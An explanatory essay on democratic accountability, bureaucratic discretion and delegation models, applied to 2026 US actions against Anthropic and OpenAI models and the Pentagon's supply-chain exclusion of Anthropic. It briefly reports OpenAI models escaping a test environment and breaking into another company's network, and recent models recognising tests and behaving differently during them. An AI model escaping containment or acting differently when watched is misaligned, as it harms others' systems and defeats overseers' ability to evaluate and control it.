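# Democratic accountability and bureaucratic discretion in governing advanced AI

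## Accountability and discretion: the basic ideas

Bureaucratic discretion is an official's freedom to choose among several lawful actions. Democratic accountability is the set of arrangements that make officials answer to voters for those choices, directly or through several steps. Governments now exercise a good deal of discretion over the most capable AI systems. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) later noted in a letter to the administration. Within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, the company switched off both models for every customer in the world.

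Nobody else in government had to agree to the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. Anthropic could object, and did so while complying. Members of Congress could demand explanations afterwards, and a judge could step in only if somebody sued.

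### What counts as accountability

In political talk, "accountability" often means little more than good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

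Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some think reporting and debate suffice. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. A fine or dismissal would qualify, as would ruinous publicity or a forum's power to block or amend the decision. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only publish findings may still cause a minister serious trouble in parliament.

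This test excludes several things people commonly call accountability. Publishing documents is transparency, and it becomes accountability only when some forum can use them to question the author. Consulting the public before a decision is participation. Giving an agency orders is control, which is broader than accountability because a superior can direct a subordinate without asking for an explanation.

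A minister in a parliamentary system such as Britain's easily meets the test of accountability, because members of parliament can demand information, ask questions in the chamber and force a resignation. An American cabinet secretary faces similar questions in congressional hearings, but short of impeachment only the president can dismiss a secretary, so the people asking the questions are not the ones who can punish. An agency head lower down answers to more forums at once, including the department's secretary, legislative committees, auditors and courts. Kessler's appearance before the House committee is typical, in that members got information and some debate but could not lift the restriction.

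Judges are an unusual case. A judge explains a ruling in writing, the losing side can contest it, and a higher court may reverse it, but a US federal judge keeps the post for life unless removed by impeachment. Reversal changes the decision without affecting the judge's job, which still meets Bovens's definition of accountability. This job security has a good purpose, because a judge who feared dismissal would be a poor forum for holding to account the officials who appear in court.

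Company directors are accountable to shareholders, who can question them and vote them out, but their accountability to the general public is much weaker. Bovens calls this weaker relation social accountability and leaves open how often it amounts to full accountability, because the power to judge and punish is often missing. An AI company that publishes its safety policy supplies information, but no one has the right to question and penalise it unless a law or contract grants that right. The regulation of medical devices that use AI is an example of full accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements against Bovens's conditions and gave the US Food and Drug Administration's regime the top rating. Makers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can recall a product or withdraw its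 authorisation. Rost was the only rater and offers the wider pattern in the ratings as a hypothesis, but the three elements of accountability are clear enough in the device regime.

Two practical difficulties recur. An official who answers to several forums may find that each applies a different standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people took part in a decision that no outsider can tell who made it. The senators who wrote about the June letter sent their questions to six senior officials and asked about the roles of at least seven agencies and offices.

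More accountability is not always better. Bovens gives three standards for judging an accountability arrangement: whether it helps elected bodies steer the executive, whether it curbs abuse of power, and whether it helps government learn from its mistakes. These standards can conflict. A court that strikes down a regulation may prevent an abuse while overriding elected representatives, and relentless auditing can make a capable agency timid.

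### The chain from voters to agencies

In a representative democracy, power passes down a chain. Voters lend it to legislators, who delegate part of it to the executive, where ministers or secretaries delegate part of that to agencies and their staff. In each delegation, the principal grants power and the agent uses it on the principal's behalf, a relationship that political scientists have also modelled formally. Everyone in the middle of the chain is an agent to those above and a principal to those below. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, from civil servants up to voters.

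American voters elect Congress and the president separately, so an agency has two principals. Congress writes the agency's statutes and funds it, while the president directs its leaders.

Officials get discretion from the wording of the law that grants them authority. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the Commerce Department based the June letter on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress let it control emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress left officials much of the job of deciding which technologies are emerging and which are essential.

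Some checks operate before an official acts. The legislature writes the statute and can narrow or repeal it. It also sets the budget, and can attach conditions to the money or refuse it. Many regulations go through public consultation. The president nominates the heads of agencies and the Senate confirms many of them, but the power to dismiss them matters as much as the power to appoint them. For ninety years Congress could protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal at will, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, counts this among the largest changes in a period of upheaval for administrative law.

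Other checks come afterwards, including hearings held by legislators. Agencies must often give written reasons, which courts use in judicial review to decide whether an official acted within the law and explained the action adequately. Inspectors general, who audit departments from within and report to both Congress and the department's head, can expose waste or misconduct but cannot order anyone to stop it. The press has no formal powers, but it frequently alerts the bodies that do. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the government did not publish its June order or the reasons and legal basis for it. Outsiders learned of them from the company and from reporters.

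### Rules, orders, contract conditions and requests

The form of an official's action strongly affects which of these checks apply. In the United States, the central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets procedures for two kinds of agency decision, rules and orders, and restates the law of judicial review.

A rule sets policy for the future, usually for a whole class of people or firms. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes the usual steps in its *Administrative Procedure Act*. The agency publishes notice of its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone interested may send in written comments. The agency then issues the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, in most cases at least thirty days before it takes effect. Under the text in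 the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency can skip notice and comment for good cause if it gives its reasons with the rule. Congress also exempted rules that involve military or foreign affairs functions, and rules about grants, benefits and contracts. In 1973 ACUS recommended limiting the military and foreign affairs exemption to matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, but Congress has not changed it.

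An order determines the legal position of a particular party, for instance by granting or revoking a licence. If another statute requires a hearing on the record, the Act provides for something close to a trial. The Act prescribes almost no procedure for other orders, which are by far the most common form of government action, so a company may get no warning and no chance to reply. Its remaining recourse is to challenge the order in court. ACUS's *Judicial Review of Agency Action* describes a presumption that those harmed by an agency's action can challenge it once it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. A judge can suspend the action while the case proceeds.

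Judges reviewing an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act ask whether it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether they would have made the same choice. The agency must have examined the relevant data and drawn a rational connection between the facts and its decision. Courts have reversed agencies for ignoring a key aspect of the problem, departing from past practice without explanation, and imposing disproportionate sanctions. Judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Courts can also compel a decision that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. These rules apply only where Congress has not exempted decisions from the Act, and in 2018 it exempted most export-control decisions from both the Act's procedures and its judicial review provisions.

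Officials can also make policy as customers, which Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract. A contract's conditions bind only the parties that sign it, and the public has no say in them. In a dispute, a contractor on standard federal terms typically has to keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. Much military AI is reportedly bought through "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible, fall outside the standard procurement rules, and have only the dispute procedures the parties wrote into them. Still, a buyer may reasonably specify what it is buying, and the Pentagon has obvious reasons not to want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out. A company can also refuse to sign, though how freely it can do so depends on how badly it needs the customer.

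An informal request carries no legal force. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that it did so at the government's request, in a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model was about as capable as Mythos (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The administration describes its arrangements for reviewing new models as voluntary, and the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

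By that account, a court would have little to review, because there is no order, no final action and no duty to give reasons. Requests are quick, they leave room for technical discussion, and a company may even welcome one. But OpenAI received this request within two weeks of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, and it had reason to wonder what consequences a refusal would bring. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they seek changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls, and what records they keep of such conversations.

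### Frontier models and the strain they put on the chain

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions in biology. "Near the limit" is hard to measure, so lawmakers have used the computing power that went into training, the developer's revenue, and what the model can do in tests.

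California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, sets thresholds based on computing power and revenue. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models have extra duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Numbers like these leave officials little discretion. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Fixed numbers go out of date, however, and only the legislature can change them. A test of ability, such as the comparison with Mythos, tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to run the test and decide which results are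 alarming.

Speed is the most obvious strain on the chain. Caputo cites the recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, where the agency spent three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number. By contrast, the Commerce Department imposed, narrowed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within eighteen days, less time than a published rule normally takes to come into effect. When the senators wrote on 3 August, the restrictions had been gone for a month.

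The companies also hold most of the knowledge. According to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), developers often keep key information proprietary, and tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use. Giving the information to a regulator does not make it public, because the trade-secret exception in the Freedom of Information Act still protects it, as Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*. Rost adds that recent models can detect that someone is testing them and behave differently, a problem that disclosure cannot solve. These difficulties threaten what Caputo calls scrutability, the ease with which overseers can understand a decision and identify who made it. A forum that cannot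 follow the evidence has no good way to judge the answers to its questions.

Secrecy also complicates accountability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials can have good reasons for withholding details, since publishing a working jailbreak would teach attackers to use it, and disclosing intelligence about a foreign military may expose its source. But secrecy would also conceal a weak case. Officials can still share information with some forums without making it public. The senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, and judges can read sensitive evidence in private.

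### What to ask of any decision

The senators put nine questions to the administration, many of them about procedure. Six cover most of the ground, and they apply equally to a rule, an order, a contract condition or a request:

- **Legal basis.** Which statute, if any, gave the official this power, and did Congress have anything like this use in mind?
- **Published criteria.** Could a company have known beforehand what would trigger the decision?
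- **Reasons.** Did the official explain the decision, to whom, and in enough detail for someone to dispute it?
- **Forum.** Which body can question the official and see the evidence, including the secret part?
- **Speed of remedy.** Can a correction arrive while it still matters to the company, its customers or the people whom the decision was meant to protect?
- **Power to overrule.** Who can reverse the decision, and does that person depend on the official who made it?

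The same questions apply when officials decline to act. The senators' letter also described a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's network. A government that did nothing in response would also have had to explain that decision.

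## Why legislatures delegate, and when it fails

When Congress passed the 2018 export-control law, it could not have listed the technologies its members would later worry about, so it left that job to officials. Legislators delegate in most technical fields for much the same reason. They have little time and few specialists, and statutes are hard to amend when the facts change.

Legislatures also have less flattering reasons to delegate. Critics have long held that members of Congress hand over hard choices to escape blame. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, think the critics exaggerate. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a component or buy it. Writing detailed legislation takes time and invites vote-trading in committee, while an agency may use its freedom to pursue a policy that legislators dislike. Members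 of Congress, who want above all to keep their seats, delegate up to the point where these drawbacks balance.

### The basic model

A short calculation illustrates this balance. Suppose a legislature has to decide how strictly to oversee AI developers. The right strictness, t, depends on facts such as how dangerous current systems are, and is equally likely to be any value from −1 (very light) to 1 (very strict). Only the agency's experts observe t. The legislature wants policy to equal t, but the agency wants t + b, where b is its bias. If b is positive, officials prefer more oversight than legislators would choose if they knew the same facts. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and t, so doubling an error quadruples the loss.

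Legislators could write a fixed rule into the statute. Since they don't know t, their best choice is the middle value, 0, which gives an average loss of 1/3 (the average of t²). If they instead gave the agency full discretion, it would miss by exactly b every time, for a loss of b². Discretion gives a smaller loss than the rule whenever b is less than about 0.58, so legislators may sensibly delegate to an agency that disagrees with them quite a lot.

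Legislatures can also set limits. If officials lean towards strictness, a ceiling on policy is enough. A ceiling c binds only when the agency would like to go above it, which happens when t lies between c − b and 1. The legislature is in effect choosing one policy for all those values of t, and the best single policy for a range is its midpoint. Setting c equal to the midpoint gives c = 1 − b. The ceiling then binds with probability 2b, and the squared error in those cases averages b²/3. The rest of the time the agency still misses by b, so the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

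| Agency's bias (b) | Fixed rule at 0 | Full discretion | Ceiling at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.117 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.490 | 0.261 |

An agency with a bias of 0.7 does worse than a fixed rule if left alone, but better than the rule under a ceiling of 0.3. As the bias grows towards 1, the ceiling falls to 0 and the agency has no freedom left, so the result is the fixed rule again.

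Real statutes contain such limits. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a farm law that lets officials set price supports only between sixty and ninety per cent of a benchmark called parity. A limit like this works only if a court can tell when the agency has crossed it, so an instruction to act reasonably does little to restrain a biased agency.

### When officials change, or know too little

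So far the agency has had one steady bias and perfect knowledge. Neither is realistic, and relaxing either assumption can reverse the result.

Suppose elections alternate control of the agency between officials with a bias of 0.2 and officials with a bias of −0.9, who want much lighter oversight than the legislature does. The average loss from full discretion is then 0.425, which is worse than under the fixed rule. The average bias is −0.35, and a steady bias of that size would produce a loss of about 0.12. The rest of the loss comes from the swing between the two sets of officials.

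A permanent floor of −0.1 and ceiling of 0.8 would reduce the average loss to about 0.23. The legislature needs the floor to constrain one set of officials, but it also binds the other set, whose bias is 0.2. With only the ceiling, the loss from this second set would be 0.035. Adding the floor raises it to 0.141, because these officials can no longer relax oversight when the facts justify it.

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that this kind of precaution damages agencies. In a passage that Epstein and O'Halloran quote, he writes that today's majority can best protect its policy from tomorrow's by specifying an agency's work in "excruciating detail". Legislators who do this know that they are giving the agency cumbersome and technically unsuitable structures. In Moe's wider account, a programme's opponents can add to the damage by demanding such structures as a condition of letting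 the bill pass, so an agency may perform badly because some of the people who designed it wanted it to.

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, argued that politicians who distrust their successors, or their own short-term temptations, can make a promise believable by giving the power to someone they cannot easily instruct. Central banks are the usual example. Investors know that a government promising low inflation has an incentive to stimulate the economy before an election, so they are more likely to believe the promise when the central bank sets interest rates. Majone saw such a body as more a trustee than an agent, valuable because it does not share the politicians' changing wishes.

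The same arithmetic shows why legislators might want an independent agency. A steady bias of 0.4 gives them a loss of 0.16, far less than the 0.425 from the alternating agency. But they give up an easy way to correct the agency if its steady bias turns out to be large. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, American law allows agencies much less of this independence.

Agencies may also know less than they do in the basic model. If officials can only estimate t, with an error variance of 0.2, an agency with a bias of 0.4 produces an expected loss of 0.36, of which 0.16 comes from the bias and 0.20 from the error. A fixed rule would do slightly better, with a loss of 0.333, because the agency's research reduces the loss from uncertainty by less than its bias adds.

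Huber and McCarty (2004) argue in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* that weak agencies are also harder to control. A capable official can easily comply with a statute. An ineffective one often fails to produce the policy she intends, so to reduce the risk of breaking the law she must aim for a policy far from the one she prefers. At some point compliance is no longer worth the effort to her, so threats of punishment work worst on the weakest agencies. Huber and McCarty add that politicians in such a system have little incentive to reform either the agencies or the courts. Their argument concerns countries with generally weak bureaucracies, unlike the United States. But a capable state can still have a weak office in a new field, so the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, matters for political control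 of the agency as well as for its competence.

### How much Congress delegates

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992. For each law they calculated the share of major provisions that gave the executive discretion, then subtracted a score for the procedural constraints attached. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average law scored 18. Twenty-five laws left the executive no discretion, and many of these dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. The highest-scoring laws covered subjects such as military conscription, health research and clean air.

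Members of Congress tend to delegate when it helps them politically. They write tax law themselves because they can include favours for particular industries. They get no credit when planes land safely and plenty of blame when one crashes, so they prefer to leave airline safety to experts. Congress also delegated more in technical fields, as measured by how many hearings the responsible committees held. When one party held the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber of Congress, laws gave agencies less discretion, scoring about 4 points lower against an average of 18. This fits the idea that legislators trust an agency less when they expect it to be more biased.

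A later study, *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, found that more than 99 per cent of significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016 delegate some power to agencies. The two results can be reconciled because the later study searched the text of the laws and agencies' subsequent regulations, which would catch small grants of power that the magazine summaries used by Epstein and O'Halloran left out. Most major laws also attach conditions to the power they delegate.

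The older index, however, counts every provision equally, a weakness that matters for AI. A single clause that lets officials decide which emerging technologies are essential to national security may give them more power than forty narrow clauses, and the score would not reflect this.

### Patrols, alarms and procedures

Legislators can watch an agency directly, through hearings, audits and demands for documents. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls this "police patrol" oversight and contrasts it with "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for the people an agency affects to complain. Those people already know the subject and do most of the monitoring, so a member of Congress can oversee many agencies with a small staff.

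The distinction changed how scholars read congressional inactivity. Congress seldom cut an agency's budget or rejected a nominee, and many observers had concluded that it did not care. But if officials know that an alarm will bring punishment, they may avoid doing anything that would set one off. As Epstein and O'Halloran explain, perfect control and complete neglect would look the same from outside. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, noted that scholars had tended to assume either that experts will mislead legislators or that oversight will stop them.

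More recent evidence weakens the claim that Congress neglects oversight. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) suggests that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concludes that oversight significantly affects agencies, though he thinks Congress is poorly organised to provide it.

Even a well-informed Congress may struggle to undo what an agency has done, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). New legislation needs the House, the Senate and the president, except in the rare case of a veto override. If an agency shifts policy to a point that any one of the three prefers to the original bargain, that one will block the correction. Even when all three object, they negotiate from the new policy and will probably not return to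 the original one. The president can also dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders without anyone's consent, so Congress has the stronger reason to settle an agency's structure and procedures in advance.

McCubbins and colleagues argued in 1987 that much of administrative law helps legislatures control agencies. Procedures determine whose information an agency must consider and who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must prove its product safe before selling it, which favours patients, while regulators had to prove an industrial chemical dangerous before they could stop its sale, which favoured manufacturers. A legislature can use such choices to stack the deck for the groups it meant to help. Because those groups keep pressing the agency as their needs change, policy can adjust on what the scholars call autopilot, with no new statute.

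Procedures also delay agencies, which gives legislators time to act. An agency that must publish a proposal and take comments cannot present Congress with a finished policy and new beneficiaries ready to defend it. Export controls are exempt from these requirements, which is why the June order came without that advance notice.

In Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, 79 per cent of laws required procedures beyond those of the Administrative Procedure Act, 55 per cent required reports, and half set a time limit, or sunset, on the delegated power. Normally, opponents of an agency's action need the House, the Senate and the president to undo it. When the agency's authority expires, its supporters need all three to renew it, so a determined minority can end a useful programme by blocking renewal. Reporting requirements take Congress less effort than other forms of routine monitoring, but the agency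 writes the reports.

The evidence that procedures deliver control is mixed. *Political Control Versus Expertise* (Bawn 1995) showed that legislators face a trade-off, because procedures that improve an agency's technical decisions often let policy drift, while those that tighten political control add little technical knowledge. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* describes a direct test. When the federal government restructured the fees that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays to physicians, the agency responded more to doctors who expected cuts than to those the reform was meant to benefit. In a survey of state administrators, Woods found that required cost-benefit tests were associated with less perceived influence for elected officials. Perceptions are weak evidence, but this finding is consistent with the Medicare result.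 Procedures also do not make agencies act. According to *Handmaidens of the legislature*, agencies routinely take years, and sometimes decades, to issue regulations after Congress authorizes them.

### Where frontier AI departs from the model

In the basic model the agency is the expert, but with frontier AI the developers usually know most, and the agency's error depends partly on what they choose to reveal. A legislature could respond by letting the companies set their own level of strictness, but that is also delegation, to an agent that probably prefers lighter oversight. If the company's bias is −0.7, full discretion produces a loss of 0.49, and a floor of −0.3 reduces the loss to 0.261. This mirrors the earlier example and supports setting minimum duties in law even where the company understands its product far better than any official.

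Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outside complaints, works unevenly for advanced AI. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company objected publicly within hours. If the department had been too lenient, few people outside the companies would have known enough to complain. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that airline safety suits delegation partly because anyone can see when the system fails. A dangerous AI capability, however, may stay hidden until somebody uses it. Employees who see test results could report problems, at some risk to their careers.

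The legislature may also have no settled view. McCubbins and colleagues treat the coalition that passed a law as the principal, and drift as movement away from that coalition's bargain. The coalition that passed the 2018 export-control law made no bargain about chatbots that can find software flaws. Officials applying the law to such systems are choosing a policy for the first time, so there is no earlier bargain against which to measure their drift. Their decisions may then shape what legislators want, as companies and users adapt to the policy and begin to defend it.

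The squared loss in the model weights too much oversight and too little equally, but some mistakes may be impossible to undo. Suppose errors of leniency are weighted four times as heavily, because nobody can recall an AI model once thieves have copied it. The best fixed rule then rises from 0 to 1/3, with an expected loss of 0.593. Under full discretion, an agency that leans towards strictness by 0.4 produces a loss of 0.16, and one that leans towards leniency by the same amount produces a loss of 0.64, which is worse than the fixed rule. Anyone who thinks delay is the graver error, because it holds back medical research or lets a rival country get ahead, can reverse the weights and prefer the lenient agency. People who disagree about which agency to trust often do so because they weight these errors differently.

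Controls that work after the event, including alarms, lawsuits and sunset clauses, are weaker when the harm is irreversible. Delay before the event does not reliably help either. Notice and comment slows an agency that wants to restrict a model, and the company can release the model in the meantime. If the law required approval before release, the same delay would hold back the company. By choosing which side must wait, legislators decide who bears the burden of proof, and if they pass nothing, the agency bears it.

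### Delegating to AI systems

If government is short of expertise, officials might get some of it from AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, treats delegating to AI as a version of the problem legislatures already face with agencies. An agency knows more than the legislature that created it and may have different goals, and the same could be true of an AI system. Administrative law has long dealt with giving power to experts whom their overseers do not fully understand.

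Caputo argues that a delegation should have a specific purpose and limits, and that some decisions may need to stay with people, such as setting the thresholds for critical risks or deciding how armed forces use autonomous AI. Where overseers cannot judge whether an answer is right, they can still require reasons and a record, as courts do with agencies. The reasons must be the real ones, not a justification assembled afterwards. People affected should have a chance to comment, and the system should have to respond. Caputo also argues that relying on a more competent agent is often sensible, since a legislature that tried to do all the work of its agencies would no longer function well as a legislature.

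Caputo gives examples of tasks a company might hand over to an AI system. The system could propose the thresholds at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, and a human would accept or reject the proposal. It could decide where to send red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, with humans approving large shifts. It could also divide computing power among users, which Caputo thinks may one day need procedural protections like those for welfare benefits. He presents these ideas as preliminary and offers no rule for deciding which tasks to hand over.

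The hard part is that nobody knows the system's bias. In the model, an AI that observes t perfectly but is equally likely to have a bias of 0.6 or −0.6 produces a loss of 0.36, more than a fixed rule does, although its average bias is zero. Caputo hopes that research into how AI systems reach their decisions will eventually make them easier to inspect than human officials, so that overseers could measure the bias and correct it. But recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which gives some reason for caution. A regulator that relied on a model made by a company it regulates would have a further problem.

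Government agencies already use AI for many other tasks. Caputo's later article on administrative law cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses, 445 of them officially "high-impact". He thinks these tools might help government escape what he calls the capability-accountability trap, in which government must become more sophisticated to handle new technology, which makes it harder to oversee. AI could summarise a long technical record for a judge or a congressional committee and point out the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion.

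Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, is more worried about who inherits such systems. Because an AI model's output is uncertain, officials who use it need fixed criteria and records to determine which decisions pass and which need further review. These make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but they also give a later government stable checks to test its measures against. Its appointees can draft a doubtful measure, see whether the checks flag it, and revise the wording until they have a version that looks lawful and still weakens a constraint on their power. Previously, they would have had to persuade many human officials, any of whom might refuse or leak.

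In Peterson's formal model, the probability that such a government succeeds in this way is 1 − exp(−(μ + ηxs)). Here x is the share of official work that runs through the system, s is how standardised the checks are, η is how easily insiders can exploit what they learn, and μ is the risk that would exist anyway. Because x and s are multiplied, raising both at once is especially risky. For example, if μ is 0 and η is 1 (values chosen only for illustration), raising both x and s from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the probability from about 9 per cent to about 30 per cent.

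More standardisation therefore helps at first but may later do harm. The early steps expose blatant abuses, but each further step deters fewer of them and still makes the boundary easier to learn. Peterson argues that better records for outside overseers reduce the risk, while uniform approval criteria that insiders can reuse across agencies increase it, and that reforms usually combine the two. He would limit how many drafts political leaders can run through the checks, keep reviewers separate from the people who carry out policy, and make appeals quick enough to reverse an abuse before it has lasting effects. Governments under pressure to save money may expand the system before any of these safeguards are in place, and later governments may find it too expensive to dismantle fully.

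Peterson considers a good objection to his argument. Clearer criteria may shrink the grey area that a hostile government would exploit, and if it shrinks fast enough, the danger he describes disappears. His argument is theoretical and not yet supported by data, but researchers could test its prediction that, after a change of government, a larger share of contested decisions will survive review in agencies with more widely used and more standardised AI systems.

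## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Congress has given the US defense secretary two powers to keep risky suppliers out of sensitive computer systems, and in March 2026 Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic. The company sued in two courts. A trial judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and a month later a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. The rulings differ largely because of a few words in the two statutes, which also affect how much discretion a defense secretary has over the military's other software suppliers.

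### The contract and the two prohibited uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military used versions of the models called Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms.

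Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy on the Pentagon's systems or see how the military used the models.

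In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an internal memorandum instructing officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This is what Tillipman calls regulation by contract, because the memorandum set policy for a whole industry without a statute or public comment.

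Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei defended the prohibition on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for them, something a manufacturer ought to know about its own product. He defended the prohibition on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a political judgement, which an AI company has no special authority to make. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

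The Pentagon had its own grievances. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose.

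### From ultimatum to exclusion

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

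Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, agencies with no part in national defence, including the regulator of the federal mortgage companies, began cutting off access.

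The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, writing "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

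### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Congress passed the older one after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The newer one is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to sue in two places because anyone excluded under the newer law has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

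| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

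Under either law, the secretary must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, readily found that Anthropic did not fit the older definition. She reasoned that an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system acts covertly, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in public. If a supplier could become a potential enemy of the United States by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract, she reasoned, the limits that Congress placed on the secretary would mean nothing.

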